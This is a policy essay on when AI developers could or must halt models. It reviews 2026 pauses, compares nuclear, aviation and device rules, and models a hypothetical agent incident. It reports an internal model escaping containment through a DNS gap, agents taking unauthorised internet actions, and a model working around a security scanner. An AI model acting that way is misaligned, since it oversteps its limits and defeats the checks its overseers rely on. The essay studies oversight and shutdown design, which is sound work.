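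OpenAI at least partly kept a promise to pause. Its safety framework committed it to pausing a model's development at a "Critical" level of risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On August 7, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached that level in hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, explains that some training and tests continued under the strictest security while many others remained paused.

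### When developers have halted

Developers have stopped systems or delayed them on several occasions:

| When | Developer | What stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google | Gemini's images of people | Faulty content |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | An update to GPT-4o, worldwide | The model flattered users too much |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and two weeks of training on upcoming models | Hugging Face breach and evidence about Astra |
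| By September 1, 2026 | Anthropic | Some training | Agents took unauthorised actions on the internet |
| September 25, 2026 | OpenAI | Training, tests and tool use of its most capable models | A model escaped a restricted environment |
| September 28, 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was too likely to exceed its instructions |

Zhang and colleagues mention the Gemini case. Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI says it can return to an earlier model worldwide, as it did with GPT-4o. Anthropic's pause applied to reinforcement learning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1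 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In another case, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model that had deliberately worked around a security scanner, and rebuilt its safeguards.

In these halts, developers stopped only training, internal use, a planned release or one feature. Each of these cost much less than taking a leading model off sale altogether and losing every customer. Anthropic did withdraw its best models from sale in June, but only because the Commerce Department left it little choice.

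The 2026 pauses also mostly came after the damage was done. OpenAI was free to stop the ExploitGym test in June but did not, and it later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This is the best practical argument for requiring developers to halt. Under a rule to stop the test unless they could show the alarm was false, staff would not have needed to understand how serious the alarm was.

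A rule that allows or requires developers to halt first works only if they can shut the model down. On September 20, an internal OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alarm came within 15 minutes and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, five times as long as OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI announced its wider pause five days later, and decided to abandon the model's training and start again.

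Developers can find such faults through drills. The Chinese company Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had run a full live emergency drill within the past year, and that its plan named an incident commander and kept staff on duty at all hours.

### How older industries do it

American nuclear plants have rules that allow operators to halt first and rules that require it. In an emergency, 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets operators depart from the plant's licence conditions if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no equally protective action within those conditions is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure. The operators don't have to call the government first, but they must report any departure from the plant's technical specifications within an hour.

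Other conditions require a shutdown. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, such as a maximum pressure, the operators must shut it down and notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They may not restart it until the commission agrees. For lesser problems, the standard specifications for many plants set deadlines. Operators who cannot meet a required condition, and have no other permitted remedy, must begin preparing to shut down within an hour and stop the reactor within seven hours.

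Under 14 CFR 91.3, a pilot facing an emergency in flight may break any of the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires, and must send a written report only if the aviation regulator asks for one. Airline crews must report any such deviation within ten days of returning to base. Reporting on request works because air traffic controllers can usually see that an aircraft has left its course. Nobody outside an AI developer can see when it halts an internal model, so officials would not know to ask for a report.

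Medical device makers can begin a recall without waiting for permission. Under 21 CFR 806, a company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report this within ten working days of starting. If it decides a correction does not need a report, it must keep a record of its reasons for inspectors. The Food and Drug Administration can order a recall when a company refuses to act and the danger is serious enough.

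A reporting deadline of ten working days would be too slow for AI. A faulty pump cannot hurt anyone at a hospital that has sent it back, but after a developer stops an agent, the passwords it copied may still be circulating, and another company's agents may be exploiting the same weakness. The record of unreported corrections is a better model, because it would let officials check later whether a developer had stopped something serious without reporting it.

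The nuclear rules also give the decision to somebody on shift. OpenAI's alarm rule similarly directs the teams on call to pause an activity. A law that required a chief executive's approval could delay a halt by hours in the middle of the night.

### Keeping essential services running

The main objection to halting first is that hospitals, power companies and emergency services may rely on the system. A patient could die because an AI model stopped sorting urgent referrals, even if the danger that prompted the halt was real. Developers can often avoid this by stopping less:

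| What the developer stops | What continues | Danger that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Everything else | Other agents doing the same thing |
| One customer's account | All other customers | The same behaviour in other accounts |
| One ability, such as running code | Written answers | Dangerous advice |
| The newest model, replaced by an older one | Most services, less well | Weaknesses that both models share |
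| Everything | Nothing | Copies outside the developer's control |

The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider most of these steps when writing the rules, including switching to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

OpenAI already offers its customers the smallest kind of halt, which stops a single task. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. Stopping the task does not undo what the agent has already done.

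A partial halt can be worth more than a complete one. Suppose that switching off a model's tools would cost customers $20 million a day and prevent 90 percent of a $1 billion loss, while stopping everything would cost $144 million and prevent all of it. The complete halt would cost $124 million more and prevent at most $100 million more in damage, so it would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain. If the possible loss were $10 billion, the complete halt would prevent up to $1 billion more, and would be the better choice whenever the danger was more than 12.4 percent likely.

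Exempting essential services from a halt is also risky, because it keeps the dangerous system running where a failure would hurt people most. Attackers would have a reason to break into a hospital's account if it stayed open after the others closed. A law could limit the exemption to a short list of named services and to the hours they need to switch to something else. Those services should have a fallback anyway, since AI models sometimes go offline for ordinary technical reasons.

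### Other objections

Shutting down an agent abruptly can destroy evidence by erasing its working memory, and investigators may learn more by watching it run. Developers can usually cut the agent's network connection first, copy its memory and then stop it. This takes longer than an immediate shutdown but much less time than asking a government for permission. If the agent is hurting somebody and the developer can't isolate it, stopping the harm should come before saving the evidence.

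**Contracts.** Customers may demand compensation if a service stops without warning. Many cloud contracts let the provider suspend service over a security risk, but a developer unsure whether its clause applies could lose hours consulting lawyers. It may prefer to wait for an order, because it could then tell customers that the law gave it no choice. A duty to halt would give it the same defence. A law that only permits halts could protect a developer from claims over a halt made in good faith and promptly reported. That protection should not cover the mistake that made the halt necessary, so a developer that ignored a month of alarms would still be liable for the resulting harm.

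A developer could conceal a problem by stopping a system, repairing it and restarting it before anyone asked questions. Even a developer that hides nothing could restart too early. In July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days after taking the agents' shared server offline, and the Hugging Face break-in began four days later. An outside engineer who had heard about the first halt might have asked why the agents were using the server.

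A developer could use a claimed danger as an excuse to cut off a customer that competes with it. Requiring the developer to treat all customers with the same risk alike would make this harder. Cooperation between developers can also raise suspicions of collusion. TechSpot reports that calls by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for a slowdown helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. Warning a rival about a dangerous flaw is different from agreeing with that rival to stop selling, but cautious lawyers might block both unless the law clearly allows warnings.

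A halt trigger set too low can cause the disruption it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if a leading index fell by 7 percent. The rule closed them twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, as investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. Regulators then suspended the rule.

For AI, the cost of a low trigger depends mainly on how much each halt stops. The medium trigger in the earlier example of 10,000 flagged events produced about 200 false alarms a year and caught 9 real dangers. If each false alarm stopped one internal test at a cost of $1 million, the false halts would cost about $200 million a year, which would be worthwhile if each real danger threatened $100 million in damage. If each false alarm instead stopped all customer use for a day, at a cost of $144 million, the false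 halts would cost nearly $29 billion a year. An automatic duty to halt is therefore much easier to justify for single tests, tasks and accounts than for a whole product.

People can also game a trigger. A developer could adjust its monitors until they seldom raised a severe alarm, though outside assessors could test the monitors for this. A hostile customer could provoke alarms to knock a service offline. Stopping that customer's account before the whole service would limit this risk.

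### What a developer would owe after a halt

The Kill Switch Act sets out duties that would suit any emergency halt. After receiving an order, the developer must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its activity), tell operators and users how the order may affect them as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The Secretary must verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. These duties apply only after an order, so a developer that halted voluntarily would owe none of them. Congress could extend the preservation and notification duties to voluntary halts by adding one sentence to the Act.

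A fuller set of duties might look like this:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Send the government a short notice | Within an hour of starting the halt |
| Preserve weights, logs and, where possible, the agent's working memory | Before the shutdown if this causes no dangerous delay, otherwise immediately after |
| Tell customers what has stopped and what they can use instead | Within the same hour |
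| Warn known victims | As soon as the developer identifies them |
| Warn other developers about a weakness they may share | Within a day |
| Explain what has changed | Before restarting |

Customers hold part of the evidence. When OpenAI stops a customer's task, it tells the customer to keep the relevant requests and tool-use records, review what the agent has already changed, and not retry the task automatically.

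Developers can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, but not every developer is a member. Arnold and Llerena suggest the government should also be able to pass warnings to vulnerable companies. An official could warn every user of a flawed program without saying which developer's agent had exploited it.

Before restarting, the developer should explain when and how it intends to resume, what new safeguards it will use, whether any harm is continuing and what it still does not know. Arnold and Llerena wanted OpenAI to answer these questions in July. A stronger rule would require official permission to restart, as is required for a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit. But a developer that expected to wait weeks for permission would be less willing to halt voluntarily. The law could require only an explanation after a voluntary halt, and give officials a day or two to object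 to restarting after a mandatory one.

### One incident under each rule

A hypothetical incident shows how the rules differ. At 2:00 on a Saturday morning, AI agents that a developer rents to customers start exploiting a flaw in widely used office software. They break into one outside company every five minutes. A severe alarm sounds at 2:15, and by 2:45 the staff on call have failed to show that it is false. Halting the agents takes half an hour. Forty hospitals, which run 5 percent of the agents, use them to sort urgent referrals and need five hours to switch to an older model.

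The table shows how the incident would unfold under each rule if officials took 12 hours to decide, about half as long as they took in June, and a developer free to halt were willing to do so. The number of companies broken into by each point is in brackets.

| Time | Notify and wait | Free to halt | Bound to halt | Partial halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:45 a.m. | Staff write a notice (9) | Staff wake an executive (9) | Staff begin the halt (9) | Staff wake an executive (9) |
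| 3:15 a.m. | Government has had the notice for 15 minutes (15) | Executive orders a halt (15) | All agents stop (15) | Executive orders a halt for everyone except hospitals (15) |
| 3:45 a.m. | Agents still running (21) | All agents stop (21) | Staff save the logs (15) | Only hospital agents still running (21) |
| 4:45 a.m. | Agents still running (33) | Government receives notice (21) | Government has had notice for 30 minutes (15) | Government receives notice (about 22) |
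| 8:15 a.m. | Hospitals have moved to the older model (75) | Hospitals still without service (21) | Hospitals regain service (15) | Hospitals nearly ready to move (about 24) |
| 8:45 a.m. | Agents still running elsewhere (about 81) | Hospitals regain service (21) | No change (15) | Hospitals move and the last agents stop (24) |
| 3:00 p.m. | Officials order a halt (about 152) | No change (21) | No change (15) | No change (24) |
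| 3:30 p.m. | All agents stop (about 158) | No change (21) | No change (15) | No change (24) |

Waiting for officials leads to by far the most break-ins, but the hospitals lose no service because they have time to switch. Requiring the developer to halt first leads to the fewest break-ins but leaves the hospitals without the system for five hours. The partial halt allows nine more break-ins than the required halt, without interrupting service at the hospitals.

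Small changes can alter the ranking. If the executive worried about lost sales and argued with colleagues until 10:00, the developer that was free to halt would stop its agents at 10:30, after about 102 break-ins. If an official on duty ordered the halt an hour after receiving notice, waiting for the order would lead to only 30 break-ins. If the automatic shutdown failed for two and a half hours, as OpenAI's did in September, a developer required to halt would stop its agents after 45 break-ins, more than twice as many as with a willing developer and a working switch.

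Lawmakers could combine the last two rules and require the developer to halt the agents at 2:45 for everyone except the hospitals. The agents would then break into about 18 companies, and the hospitals would lose no service. This result depends on a small exemption, because the number of companies would rise to 45 if the exempt services ran half of the agents instead of 5 percent.
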